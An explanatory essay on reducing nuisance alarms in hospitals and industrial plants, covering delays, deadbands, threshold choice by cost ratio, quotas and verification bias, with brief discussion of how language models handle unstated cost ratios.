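Repair can remove only a limited share of alarms. Clark, Kyler and Allen, in *Variations in Alarm Burden*, found that technical alarms were the second most common kind in children's wards and intensive care units, but only a little over a third as frequent as alarms for low blood oxygen. Software can also discard some obviously faulty readings. *Discrepancies between Promised and Actual AI Capabilities* (Aagaard, Aasvang and Meyhoff, 2024) describes a study of 716 ward patients in which this reduced the median from 137 to 101 alarms per patient per day, which is still far too many for a ward.

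In industrial plants, simple on-off switches for pressure or level are often the worst sources of repeated nuisance alarms, according to Octave's *Taming the wild alarm system*, which advises against using them at all. A transmitter reports the actual level instead of only on or off, so engineers can filter its signal.

### Merging duplicates and removing alarms that need no action

One fault can set off many alarms. If a pump stops, the operator may get alarms for low flow, low pressure and rising temperature within a few seconds. Engineers can search the plant's records for alarms that regularly occur together and show them as one. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of a three-day alarm flood in which two main alarms would have been enough. However, an alarm that usually accompanies another may one day occur alone,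 and the system needs to show it when that happens.

On a hospital ward, duplicate alerts often come from one alarm sent by two routes. At Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center in New Hampshire, the bedside monitor sounded after 15 seconds of low oxygen, and the system waited another 15 seconds before paging the nurse. This delay meant a nearby nurse could deal with the problem before the pager went off.

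To remove alarms that need no action, someone has to go through every configured alarm and ask what the operator should do when it sounds. exida's *Specialty Chemical Producer Executes Successful DIY Alarm Rationalization* reports that one chemical plant cut its enabled alarms from 17,188 to 4,773 and kept another 3,141 signals as notices that are not alarms. The share of alarms with the highest priority fell from 85.5% to 5.6%. The old label can't have helped anyone when most alarms carried it. These figures come from exida, whose software the plant used, and they count the alarms that could sound rather than how often they did.

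Masabo, Waswa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, analysed 16,212 hours of monitoring from 49 premature babies in a Nairobi newborn unit. Each baby wore a pulse oximeter, a sensor that shines light through the skin to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. The device sounded below 85% and also above 96%, because too much supplemental oxygen can damage a premature baby's eyes. A high reading is a good sign in a baby breathing ordinary air, and the study's protocol recommended switching off the upper limit for these babies. Staff did not do this consistently, which is partly why 57% of the oxygen alarms were for high readings. Switching off the limit for babies on ordinary air would lose no useful warning, provided that somebody switches it back on if the baby needs oxygen again. Masabo and colleagues do not report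 how many of the high-reading alarms came from these babies, so it is unknown how many alarms this would prevent.

A less drastic choice is to make an alarm quieter. Pelter and Drew suggest replacing the sound with a text message when the condition does not warrant treatment. Herdt and colleagues tried muting alarms that the operator seemed to expect, based on whether an eye tracker showed that they had just looked at the relevant reading. The 24 engineering students in the study preferred this to a standard alarm, but did not perform significantly better at the other task they were doing at the same time.

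### Combining conditions

A stopped heart can't maintain blood pressure, so Pelter and Drew propose that a monitor should treat a stopped-heart reading as false if blood pressure has not dropped at the same time. In industrial plants, software can compare the process with a model's predictions and raise no alarm for a temperature that is high but expected. Machine-learning filters apply the same kind of check to many signals at once.

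The benefit can be large. Take the example detector that catches 99% of real events and has a 5% false-alarm rate, which means about 500 false alarms a week. Add a second detector that is just as good and relies on a different signal, and sound the alarm only when both fire. If their errors are independent:

sensitivity = 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 98%

false-alarm rate = 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, or about 25 false alarms a week

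To reach the same false-alarm rate by raising the threshold on one detector, the team would have to accept a sensitivity of about 88%.

The assumption that the two detectors err independently is weak. A patient who rolls over can disturb both sensors at once, so false alarms will fall by less than that assumption predicts. The detectors may also miss the same unusual patient, which would make the loss of sensitivity smaller too. A worse problem arises when the second sensor has come off, because a rule that requires its confirmation will then block every alarm. The rule should let the first detector sound the alarm alone whenever the second has no valid reading.

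### Fitting limits to the patient or the plant

A few patients usually produce most of the alarms. In *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit*, Lansdowne, Strauss and Scully (2016) used 44,900 hours of oxygen readings from 962 patients to simulate the alarms that different settings would have raised. With a limit of 90% and a 15-second delay, a tenth of the patients accounted for 57% of the overall alarm rate. In five children's hospitals, Schondelmeyer (2018) found that a quarter of the monitored beds produced between 61% and 71% of the alarms, depending on the type of unit. Changing the limits for these patients does not change the protection of the others.

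Pelter and Drew give the example of a patient with an irregular heartbeat whose heart rate averages 135, on a ward where the alarm sounds at 130. The nurse can raise that patient's limit during treatment. Industrial plants similarly use state-based alarms, with different limits for different operating modes, so that a pressure that is normal during start-up does not set off an alarm meant for steady running.

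Reducing alarms for the patient who triggers the most isn't always safe, however. As Lansdowne and colleagues point out, a patient who is getting worse may hover around the limit and trigger the alarm repeatedly. Alarm rates also varied a great deal during each patient's stay, and 61% of the three-hour periods had no alarms. A limit that a nurse chooses one day may be wrong the next, so these limits need regular review.

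Adjusting alarm limits has had mixed results in practice. In one children's unit described by Ferreira and colleagues, adjusting heart and breathing limits by about 15% reduced alarms needing no action by up to 43%. In another study they describe, alarms rose after staff began to set individual limits. An increase can be appropriate, because some patients need tighter limits than the default. Nuclear plant operators have similarly tightened the limits on readings they suspected of drifting. But Herdt and colleagues also note that letting operators alter their own alarm settings sometimes makes them miss more events.

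Some monitors adjust the limit automatically. Welch, in *An Evidence-Based Approach to Reduce Nuisance Alarms and Alarm Fatigue*, describes one that compares each oxygen reading with the patient's own recent baseline and sounds when the reading falls well below it. At a limit of 90%, this reduced alarms by 86%, while a fixed limit with a 15-second delay reduced them by 68%. A slow decline could become the new baseline. To guard against this, the monitor allows smaller drops as the baseline approaches the limit. Welch was a vice president of Masimo, which makes the device, and his comparison did not test whether the device detected the patients who needed help.

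### Deadbands and delays

A reading that hovers around its limit can set off the same alarm over and over. Engineers call this chattering, and a common definition is three or more alarms in a minute, according to Hexagon's *Fixing your nuisance alarms just got a lot easier*. A deadband stops it by keeping the alarm on until the reading has moved back past the limit by a set amount. For example, a tank alarm might sound when the level reaches 80% but clear only when it falls below 78%. Small ripples around 80% then produce one alarm instead of dozens.

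The first alarm still sounds at 80%, so this kind of deadband loses very little. But if the level drops to 79% and rises again, the alarm has not cleared and cannot sound again, so the operator may miss the second event. Control Global's *How to reduce alarm chatter* also warns against applying the deadband to the trigger rather than to the return to normal, because that delays the operator's response to a real alarm. Deadbands do not work on switches, which have no values between on and off. Hexagon advises applying a deadband first, where possible, and then a delay.

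An off-delay keeps the alarm active for some time after the reading returns to normal, so its drawback is similar to a deadband's. An on-delay makes the system wait before it sounds the alarm. Its drawback is more serious, because the alarm never sounds for events shorter than the delay and sounds late for all others.

Hospitals have mostly studied on-delays, which greatly reduce the number of alarms because most dips in oxygen are short. Welch analysed 32 million readings from surgical wards in ten hospitals and calculated that a 15-second delay would remove 70% of alarms when the oxygen limit was 90%. In the study of 716 ward patients, requiring each abnormal reading to last a minimum time reduced the median from 101 alarms a day to 19, a much bigger reduction than removing faulty readings had achieved.

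In Nairobi, 87% of the 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less. Masabo and colleagues infer that many of them were unwarranted, but they did not check which had required action. Seven of the 49 babies died, and the analysis does not connect the alarms with those deaths or with any other emergency. Masabo and colleagues also recommend a standard 15-second delay, which is puzzling because the oximeters were already set to one. They cite Welch's finding that a 15-second delay with a limit of 88% removes over 85% of alarms while preserving the ones that matter. Welch did write that, but he also acknowledged that his data did not capture the alarms that required treatment, so his analysis could not show whether those alarms would remain.

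Short dips may be harmful when there are many of them. With a 15-second alarm delay, a patient could fall below the limit 100 times for 14 seconds each, a total of 23 minutes, without ever setting off the alarm. Aagaard and colleagues describe a study in which patients who later had heart damage had spent about 14 minutes longer below 85% than the others, although the margin of error included zero. If total time below the limit matters, a second alarm that adds it up over the past hour would account for the short dips that the delay leaves out.

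A longer averaging time has a similar effect and is easier to overlook. Oximeters display an average of the last few seconds of readings. If a patient's oxygen falls from 96% to 84% for six seconds, an 8-second average drops to 87%, below a 90% alarm limit, but a 16-second average drops only to 91.5%. Longer averaging reduces alarms in newborn units but may mask swings in oxygen, according to *Alarms, oxygen saturations, and SpO2 averaging time in the NICU* (2016). Welch recommends averaging over no more than 16 seconds.

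Lucile Packard Children's Hospital in California found a more careful way to use delays, by making them shorter as the reading gets worse. Yang, Su and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Care Provider, Patient and Family Experience*, list the main settings:

| Oxygen saturation | Delay before the alarm |
|---|---|
| 80–89% | 60 seconds |
| 70–79% | 30 seconds |
| 60–69% | 15 seconds |
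| Below 60% | None |

The most dangerous readings still trigger an alarm immediately, whereas Uber's braking delay applied even to the worst hazards. The list also has a 30-second setting for anything between 60% and 89%, presumably because a reading that moves between bands could otherwise keep restarting the delay. Staff chose settings based on each child's target saturation, since some children with heart defects normally have a saturation of 75–85%.

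Besides adding delays, the hospital stopped sounding the ordinary breathing-rate alarm, while keeping the one for breathing that has almost ceased, and raised the limit for extra heartbeats to 20 a minute. *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Bedside Experience by Reducing Nonactionable Alarms* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median number of alarms per patient-day fell by 75% in intensive care and 82% in the cardiac unit, and that the reduction lasted for two years. The mean, which tracks the total that nurses hear, fell by about two-thirds, from 19.1 to 6.2 in intensive care and from 25.7 to 8.7 in the cardiac unit. It fell less than the median, evidently because a few days still had many alarms.

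### Moving the threshold

The best and most worrying evidence on changing the limit for everyone comes from *Influence of pulse oximeter lower alarm limit on the incidence of hypoxaemia* (Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman, 1997). The study randomly assigned 647 patients in a recovery room to an oxygen alarm set at 90% or 85%. The lower limit reduced alarms from 1,007 to 395, but 20% of patients in the 85% group spent more than a minute at a time with oxygen levels at or below 90%, compared with 11% in the 90% group.

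Long spells at or below 85% were also more common with the lower limit. They occurred in 6% of patients with the 85% alarm and 2% of those with the 90% alarm, even though both alarms would sound at that level. Presumably, staff who heard the earlier alarm acted before the patient's reading fell that low. A threshold determines how much time people have to respond as well as which events they hear about, and a count of missed events does not include the lost time.

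The lower limit removed about 20 alarms for each additional patient with a long spell at or below 90%. Based on the trial's percentages, nearly two-thirds of the removed alarms were true.

Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman also calculated that a 15-second delay would have removed 60% of the alarms in the group with the 90% limit, about as many as the lower limit did. A spell below 90% lasting more than a minute would still have set off the alarm, but 15 seconds later. This is the clearest reason to try a delay before moving the threshold, although the researchers never tested the delay on patients, so its effect on how soon staff respond is unknown.

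Many hospitals have considered the smaller step from 90% to 88%. In Welch's simulation it removed 45% of alarms, and he cites a unit at Johns Hopkins Hospital where alarms actually fell by 63%. Lansdowne and colleagues combined the 88% limit with a longer delay of 25 seconds, and alarms fell by 62%. Their figures imply that of every 100 alarms at the old setting, 71 were for dips that ended within a minute and 29 were for longer ones. The new setting would have raised 38 alarms, 10 for short dips and 28 for long ones, so nearly all the reduction came from short dips. This is only partly reassuring, because one long dip below 90% may count as two below 88%, and a patient who stays at 89% for an hour would trigger no alarm.

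Dartmouth-Hitchcock went much further and set its limit at 80%. Welch reports that emergency calls in its 36-bed surgical unit fell by 68% from the year before, and transfers to intensive care by half. The hospital introduced the whole monitoring and paging system at the same time, so these figures are evidence for continuous monitoring with few alarms. They can't show that 80% was safer than 85% or 90%.

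### Whether the studies could have detected harm

Most of these studies counted alarms carefully and missed events hardly at all.

| Study | Change | Fall in alarms | Evidence on missed events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman | Limit of 85% instead of 90% | 61% | Long spells of low oxygen, in about 65 patients against 35 |
| Welch | 88% and 15 seconds, simulated | Over 85% | None |
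| Lansdowne and colleagues | 88% and 25 seconds, simulated | 62% | None |
| Mammone | 88% and 15 seconds instead of 90% and 5 seconds | 65% | Arrests and breathing emergencies: 6 before, 3 after |
| Yang and colleagues | Graded delays and other changes | 75% and 82% | Emergency calls, urgent transfers and arrests: no increase |
| Masabo and colleagues | None, observation only | Not applicable | None |

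Mammone changed the oxygen alarm in the same unit that received the new electrodes. Low-oxygen alarms fell from 0.85 to 0.30 per patient per hour in that unit and rose slightly in the comparison unit. She concluded that the new setting "safely reduces" alarms that need no action. Her evidence for safety was that the unit had six cardiac arrests or breathing emergencies in the six months before the change and three in the six months after. With so few events, even a setting that doubled the true rate would have had only about a one-in-four chance of producing a statistically significant increase. The patients' monitors also still produced more than six audible alarms of all kinds an hour, and the reduction in that total was not statistically significant.

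Yang and colleagues made a better comparison, counting emergencies over a year before the change and a year after it. But their paper's abstract doesn't give the counts, so readers can't tell whether "no increase" is strong reassurance or rests on a handful of events. The COVID-19 pandemic also began between the two periods and may have changed which children were in the hospital. Philips, which sells patient monitors, says in its summary of the study, *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Bedside Experience by Reducing Nonactionable Alarms* (2026), that deaths did not increase either, but the paper's abstract does not mention deaths.

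Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman found harm with only 647 patients because they counted spells of low oxygen, which the alarm was meant to detect. About 100 patients had a long spell, enough for a fair comparison, whereas very few recovery-room patients have a cardiac arrest. A hospital testing a new limit can do the same with readings its monitors already store. Waiting for an increase in arrests would take far longer, and many missed warnings never lead to an arrest because a nurse happens to walk in.

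Ferreira and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after finding nine studies of alarm management in intensive care from 2020 to 2025. The studies were mostly quality-improvement projects and observational studies, and they rarely measured what happened to patients. Ferreira's team wrote that the findings should not be taken to show direct improvements in patient safety. They also cited a meta-analysis that found only a small overall effect on the number of alarms, which suggests that the large reductions at single hospitals are not typical.

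### The harm from leaving alarms as they are

There is still reason to act despite this lack of evidence, because a high alarm load can also harm patients, as the slower responses in Bonafide's study suggest. Lansdowne and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which relaxed oxygen limits reduced false alarms and led to the identification of more episodes of low oxygen. The opposite happened in the recovery room. Both results could be right, since a less sensitive alarm can help where staff have begun ignoring alarms but do harm where they still respond.

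Industrial standards give a rough idea of when people reach that point. According to Emerson's *Alarm Management by Numbers*, the published guidance is that one operator can manage at most about 12 new alarms an hour over the long term. The typical baby in the Nairobi study produced nine audible alarms an hour. The unit had about 60 beds and 13 nurses on a shift, so if every baby were monitored and produced alarms at that rate, each nurse would hear about 40 an hour from her own patients. Once operators pass their limit, they have to ignore some alarms, as Chemical Engineering's *Understand Cure High Alarm Rates* points out, and their managers cannot know whether they are ignoring the right ones.

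When nobody fixes nuisance alarms, people can also end up silencing every alarm, as happened with the 54-year-old man. ISA's *From Alarm Floods to Highly Protected Status* describes a plant with so many nuisance alarms that the alarm horn had been off since the plant was commissioned. Operators had to spot every new alarm by eye on a list that often included three or four pages of old ones.

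## Choosing a threshold and a delay

Once a team has decided how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, it can calculate the best threshold and use similar reasoning to choose an alarm delay.

### The cost rule

Suppose a detector has just produced a score. Sounding the alarm risks a false alarm, and staying silent risks a miss. The expected cost of each choice is:

sounding = P(no event, given the score) × cost of a false alarm

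silence = P(event, given the score) × cost of a miss

The alarm is worth raising when silence has the higher expected cost. Bayes' rule splits the odds of an event into two factors. One is the odds before anyone saw the score, *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the base rate. The other is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often that score occurs in eventful intervals than in uneventful ones. Rearranging the comparison gives the rule:

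likelihood ratio > ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* derives the best threshold from the values of the four possible outcomes. In this derivation, the cost of a false alarm is how much worse it is than correct silence, and the cost of a miss is how much worse it is than a hit. A death that no alarm could have prevented therefore adds nothing to the cost of a miss.

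Landy's example is airport baggage screening. Bombs are very rare, which favors a strict threshold, but missing one is disastrous, which favors a lenient one. He cites evidence that people choose such thresholds badly when events are rare, so it is worth calculating the threshold.

In the example of 10,000 intervals a week, 10 of them eventful, (1 − *p*)/*p* is 999. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the likelihood ratio must exceed 0.999. For two bell curves of equal width, Landy's formula converts a required likelihood ratio *L* into a threshold:

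*t* = 3.97/2 + ln(*L*)/3.97

This gives a threshold of 1.98, almost exactly halfway between the two curves. The false-alarm rate is 2.4% and the sensitivity 97.6%. Other cost ratios give very different settings:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Likelihood ratio needed | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | False alarms a week | Misses a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 8% | 99.5% | about 800 | 3 |
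| 1,000 | 1 | 2.4% | 97.6% | about 240 | 12 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.5% | 92% | about 50 | 42 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.08% | 80% | about 8 | 106 |

If a missed event is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should sound even when the chance of a real event is only about one in 1,000. About 96% of the alarms will be false, but this setting still results in the least total harm, about 470 units a week if each false alarm counts as one unit. The 5% and 1% settings considered earlier result in about 600 units each, and the 0.1% setting results in about 1,900.

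The calculation can also be reversed to find how much worse a miss would have to be than a false alarm to justify a given setting. The 0.1% setting is best only if a miss is about 12 times as bad as a false alarm. A hospital that uses this setting to detect cardiac arrests may never have discussed that ratio, and few of its doctors would accept it.

One weakness of the rule is that it treats every false alarm as equally harmful, but alarm fatigue builds up. A team can estimate the harm from fatigue by measuring how staff respond. Suppose 400 extra false alarms a week make staff act on four percentage points fewer of the real ones. With 10 real events a week, staff would miss an extra 0.4 of an event, or one for every 1,000 extra false alarms. Fatigue alone would then make each false alarm about a thousandth as bad as a miss, before counting anyone's time, so it would be hard to defend treating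 a miss as much more than 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

### Cost ratios that nobody wrote down

Suppose a manager tells a contractor or an AI agent to cut alerts as far as possible and says nothing about misses. Taken literally, the instruction gives misses no weight, so the likelihood ratio needed for an alarm becomes infinite and the best setting is one at which the alarm never sounds. A sensible contractor or agent would stop short of that, but would have to guess how much a miss matters relative to a false alarm, and the manager would not know what the guess was.

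AI models seem to make such guesses, and they differ. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that advises people whether to seek emergency care. In that test, the service recognised only 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other cases to hospital unnecessarily. The researchers gave the same 576 case descriptions to GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service. Its probability estimates ranked the cases well. When they told it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it referred rose by roughly 50%.

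A lower threshold alone would have increased unnecessary referrals, but they did not rise, so part of the gain probably came from more consistent decisions. The researchers also could not test the service itself, because its instructions are not public. They tried 18 model configurations. When the models were given no cost ratio, the ratio implied by their decisions varied widely, and some small models hardly changed their decisions when given a different ratio. Yamin and colleagues recommend stating the ratio and then testing the model at several ratios to check that it follows them.

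A model may also fail to notice that nobody has given it a ratio. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) replaced one or both costs in some decision problems with an irrelevant sentence. When asked for a direct answer, six small models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, on only 11% to 43% of the problems. Training raised this to at least 93% for five of the six. Larger models may do better without training, but someone who asks an agent to tune an alarm shouldn't count on it to ask about the cost of a miss.

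Standard performance measures can also hide an assumption about the relative harm of misses and false alarms. Engineers often choose the threshold with the highest F1 score, a kind of average of precision and sensitivity. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) points out that this ignores which error is more harmful. In the 10,000-interval example, the highest F1 score comes at a sensitivity of about 65%. That setting is right only if a miss does less than twice as much harm as a false alarm.

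In earthquake warning, too, a threshold that seems natural can lead to many missed alerts. Sending an alert only when the expected shaking reaches the level that does damage means waiting until damage is at least 50% likely, which makes sense only if a miss is no worse than a false alert. Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) simulated this policy in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, using an imaginary system that knew each earthquake's size and location immediately. Even with that knowledge, shaking at any one place varies by about a factor of two around the forecast. For very strong shaking, 63% of the outcomes were missed alerts and only 25% were correct alerts, excluding cases where the system was right not to send one.

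The researchers found that people who can tolerate false alerts do better with a threshold well below the damaging level. PreventionWeb's *California earthquake early-warning system will mean false alarms* reports that this would mean about four false warnings in the time in which two serious earthquakes would be expected. Minson, a seismologist at the U.S. Geological Survey, called that a small drawback. In Science News' *False alarms may be a necessary part of earthquake early warnings*, she says the choice depends on how the burden of acting compares with the damage it would prevent. Slowing a train unnecessarily delays it by a few minutes, while a derailment can kill people.

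### Events of unequal severity

When events differ in severity, a single threshold is too high for the serious ones and too low for the minor ones. Suppose half of the 10,000 intervals come from servers that hold customer records, where a missed attack does 10,000 times as much harm as a false alarm. The other half come from test machines, where a missed attack does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. Each half has five attacks a week.

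| | False alarms a week | Serious misses a year | Minor misses a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single threshold | about 570 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Separate thresholds | about 425 | 1.3 | 21 |

Separate thresholds reduce both false alarms and serious misses, but the team misses about 19 more attacks a year on machines where a miss matters a hundredth as much. The total cost falls by about a quarter.

The threshold has to change as the stakes rise. *Removable Defects* (2026) calls it "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant". Detectors can also differ in what they measure. In *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026), the lowest-cost warning threshold varied from sensor to sensor and changed with the assumed costs.

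### Quotas

A team with limited staff may fix the number of alerts it will accept, as U.S. Bank did with its caps. *Partial VOROS* (2025) expresses such a limit as:

(events × sensitivity) + (uneventful cases × false-alarm rate) ≤ cap

Because the cap is fixed, the threshold has to move when the numbers of events and uneventful cases change. In the example, a cap of 60 alarms a week allows a sensitivity of about 92%. If traffic doubles and the base rate stays the same, sensitivity falls to about 87%, although nobody has changed a setting.

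A quota on alarms does more harm when events cluster. If an attacker causes 100 real events in one week instead of 10, a cap of 60 alarms will leave at least 40 of them unreported, however good the detector is. The old threshold would have caught 92. The quota raises the threshold in such a week, whereas the cost rule would lower it because events have become more common. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the rule would catch about 98 events and produce about 330 alarms.

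In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) replayed recorded attack data through intrusion detectors. Four of five trained versions of one detector agreed on two alerts from a real attack, but a cap of ten alerts discarded both because earlier alerts had filled the queue. Raising the cap recovered them. In another test, a cap of ten kept both attack campaigns, while a cap of five missed both. The paper presents the first case as a counterexample, not an estimate of how often caps fail. Still, an attacker who can trigger harmless alerts could fill a queue on purpose.

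Ignoring staff limits can also cause missed warnings, because alerts may expire before anyone reads them. *PixSim* (2026), a simulation of fraud in instant payments, halved the number of analysts. Under a policy with a fixed threshold, 77% of alerts then expired unread, and the analysts caught 24% of the fraud before the payments settled. Under a policy that sent fewer alerts when the queue was long, 12% expired and the analysts caught 40%. Losses were about the same under both, probably because the fixed policy also blocked the most suspicious payments automatically. With full staffing, the fixed policy led to more fraud caught and lower losses.

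A quota is therefore a reasonable temporary way to decide which alerts people read first. But the team should record the number of alerts it excludes and their scores, since a rise in either may mean that an attack is under way or that more staff are needed.

### Delay

Each extra second of alarm delay removes the alarms that would have ended during that second and makes every remaining alarm a second later. The extra second is worth adding as long as the false alarms it removes would do more harm than the added delay does in real events.

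*Improving alarm performance in the medical intensive care unit* (Görges, Markewitz and Westenskow, 2009) reports the kind of data needed to choose a delay. According to *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU* (Pierson, 2009), an observer sat in patients' rooms for 200 hours and timed 1,214 alarms. Of these, 45% lasted less than 15 seconds, 74% less than 30 and 89% less than 60. The first 15 seconds of delay would therefore have removed about 36 alarms for each second added, the next 15 about 23, and the next 30 about 6. Some of these alarms were useful, since staff acted on 23% of the total within five minutes. The researchers calculated that a 19-second delay would remove 67% of the alarms that staff did not act on.

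The delay must also leave enough time to act. Suppose a patient suffers lasting harm 180 seconds after crossing the alarm limit, and a nurse needs 100 seconds to arrive and 40 to treat the problem. That leaves 40 seconds to spare. A 15-second delay reduces the margin to 25 seconds, and a 30-second delay reduces it to 10. With a 60-second delay, treatment finishes 20 seconds too late. The calculation should use a slow arrival rather than an average one. If the nurse takes 130 seconds to arrive, the margin is only 10 seconds before any delay is added, so even a 15-second delay is too long.

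A delay that is trivial in one system can be disastrous in another. The one-second delay in Tempe took up most of the 1.2 seconds that remained, but it would have taken less than 2% of the 64 seconds available at Guam. Earthquake warnings leave very little time for a delay. *Investigating the potential effectiveness of earthquake early warning across Europe* calculated the warning time at places where an earthquake would cause strong shaking. In the median case, fewer than 1% of these places had any warning, and it was always less than 5 seconds, so waiting 5 seconds to confirm the earthquake would have removed all of it. Lowering the threshold can give more time. In *How low should we alert?* (2022), the thresholds that best balanced missed and precautionary alerts also gave the longest warnings.

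On a hospital ward, delaying alarms may not make nurses arrive any later on average. If a 15-second delay removes half the alarms, and nurses therefore respond to the rest 15 seconds faster on average, the two effects cancel out. That is plausible where responses take minutes, as they did for the nurses Bonafide filmed, but a ward would have to measure it.

The right delay also depends on what the alarm measures. Welch, Kanter and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization*, used delays of 5 seconds for heart rate, 30 for low oxygen, 60 for blood pressure and 120 for breathing rate. With an oxygen limit of 85%, lengthening the delay from 20 to 40 seconds cut the predicted alarms from 4.8 to 2.7 per patient per day. On a 30-bed ward, that would mean 63 fewer alarms a day, but staff would be alerted to every lasting drop in oxygen 20 seconds later.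 The researchers worked for the monitor's manufacturer and did not check whether any of the suppressed alarms had needed action. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimated that an extra 10 seconds of delay would remove at most 42% of low-oxygen alarms and 55% of slow-heart-rate alarms, but only 11% of low-blood-pressure alarms.

### When the costs are unknown

Rough estimates are good enough for many decisions, although nobody knows these costs exactly and the base rate of a rare event is often a guess. If the true cost ratio in the example is 1,000 to 1 and the team sets the threshold for 300 or 3,000, its total cost rises by only about a fifth. An error of a factor of ten in either direction raises it by about 80%. The rule multiplies the cost ratio by the base rate, so errors in the base rate have about the same effect. A team that can agree only on "between 300 and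 3,000" can therefore choose a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 1% to 4% without going far wrong.

A base rate taken from the alarm's own records will be too low, because the records omit the events it missed. This makes little difference if the alarm catches most events. If it catches one in ten, the calculated threshold will be much too high, and the team will miss even more events.

When software reports a probability instead of a raw score, the rule is simpler. The alarm should sound when the probability exceeds the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a missed warning. This works only if the probabilities are accurate, and Yamin and Kelly's team found that most of the models they tested gave inaccurate ones. They propose fitting the threshold to cases that local experts have reviewed. But *Confidence Is Not a Promise* found that at a cost ratio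 of 100 to 1, a threshold fitted this way could depend on a handful of errors. On new data, one such threshold led to costs about 50% higher than the formula's. Fitting is therefore safer at moderate cost ratios and with many reviewed events.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the formula to security alerts. Its method also passes an alert to a person when the probability is slightly below the threshold but the software is very uncertain.

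People who cannot agree on a cost ratio may still agree on a minimum sensitivity. *What to expect when you are expecting earthquake early warning* proposes designing warnings so that, for example, users get a warning for at least 95% of the shaking they care about. In the 10,000-interval example, 95% sensitivity implies a cost ratio of about 260 to 1 and means about 100 false alarms a week. If staff can't cope with that many, the team needs a better detector or more people, because raising the threshold would push sensitivity below the agreed minimum.

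A team can also start from the number of false alarms it can tolerate. *Change Detection in Probability Flow ODE* (2026) describes setting a threshold from the average time between false alarms when nothing is happening, so the team doesn't have to decide how bad a miss would be. Unlike a quota, the threshold stays fixed when real events occur, and their alarms add to the false ones. But it doesn't guarantee any particular sensitivity, so the team still has to find out what the setting misses. Setting the threshold also requires enough data from uneventful periods. Some of the detectors that Moon and colleagues examined set it at the highest score seen in a trial period without attacks. With smaller samples from that period, the median number of false alarms for one detector rose from 2 to as many as 464.

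Some alarms should be exempt from these trade-offs. Pierson suggests that delays might be safe if alarms for a stopped heart or stopped breathing still sounded at once. A hospital can rule out delays, quotas and automatic closing for such alarms, whatever the calculated benefit. The list of exempt alarms has to be short, because these alarms can be false too. One patient's false stopped-heart alarms led staff to silence his whole monitor.

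## Estimating what a new setting will miss

To use the cost rule, a team needs to know how many real events each setting would catch. The team can easily count the alarms that a change would remove, because the system can log them. Counting the real events among those alarms is much harder, because staff do not normally investigate alarms that never reached them.

### Why suppressed alerts have no labels

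An alert is labeled real or false only when someone investigates it, so suppressed alerts have no labels. A team that calculates sensitivity from its own records therefore counts only the misses it has found out about in some other way. At the 0.1% setting in the 10,000-interval example, the detector catches about 421 of the year's 520 events, a sensitivity of 81%, and misses 99. If staff find out about 25 of those misses, the records contain 446 events and sensitivity appears to be 94%. If they find out about none, it appears to be 100%.

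The team can measure precision because every alert it sends gets a label, but a detector can have high precision and still miss almost everything. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) describes a test on 1.43 million transactions in which every case of laundering was labelled. One model raised 72 alerts, of which 64 were real, a precision of 89%. It missed 1,633 laundering transactions, so its sensitivity was below 4%. A crude set of rules caught 525 but raised about 150,000 alerts. A bank using the model on live transactions would have seen the high precision but had no record of the laundering the model missed.

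Doctors call this problem verification bias. The PSA blood test for prostate cancer is a typical example. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose result is above a threshold, so they rarely learn which of the others have cancer. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, checking only the positive results makes sensitivity look too high. It also makes the false-alarm rate look too high, because most of the healthy people with negative results drop out of the calculation. Statisticians can try to correct for this using the few people with negative results who did have the definitive test. But *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* found that such corrections are unreliable when there are few false negatives. This is a serious limitation for alarms, because a team may know of only two or three misses.

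The labelled cases may also differ from the unlabelled ones in a way that misleads a model. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs) from patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive test of the heart's arteries. The models predicted which of these patients would need a stent or bypass. On a standard measure of ranking, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1, they scored between 0.74 and 0.77. Among patients who had not had the test, the same models did worse than guessing at predicting serious heart events in the next 30 days, scoring between 0.38 and 0.48.

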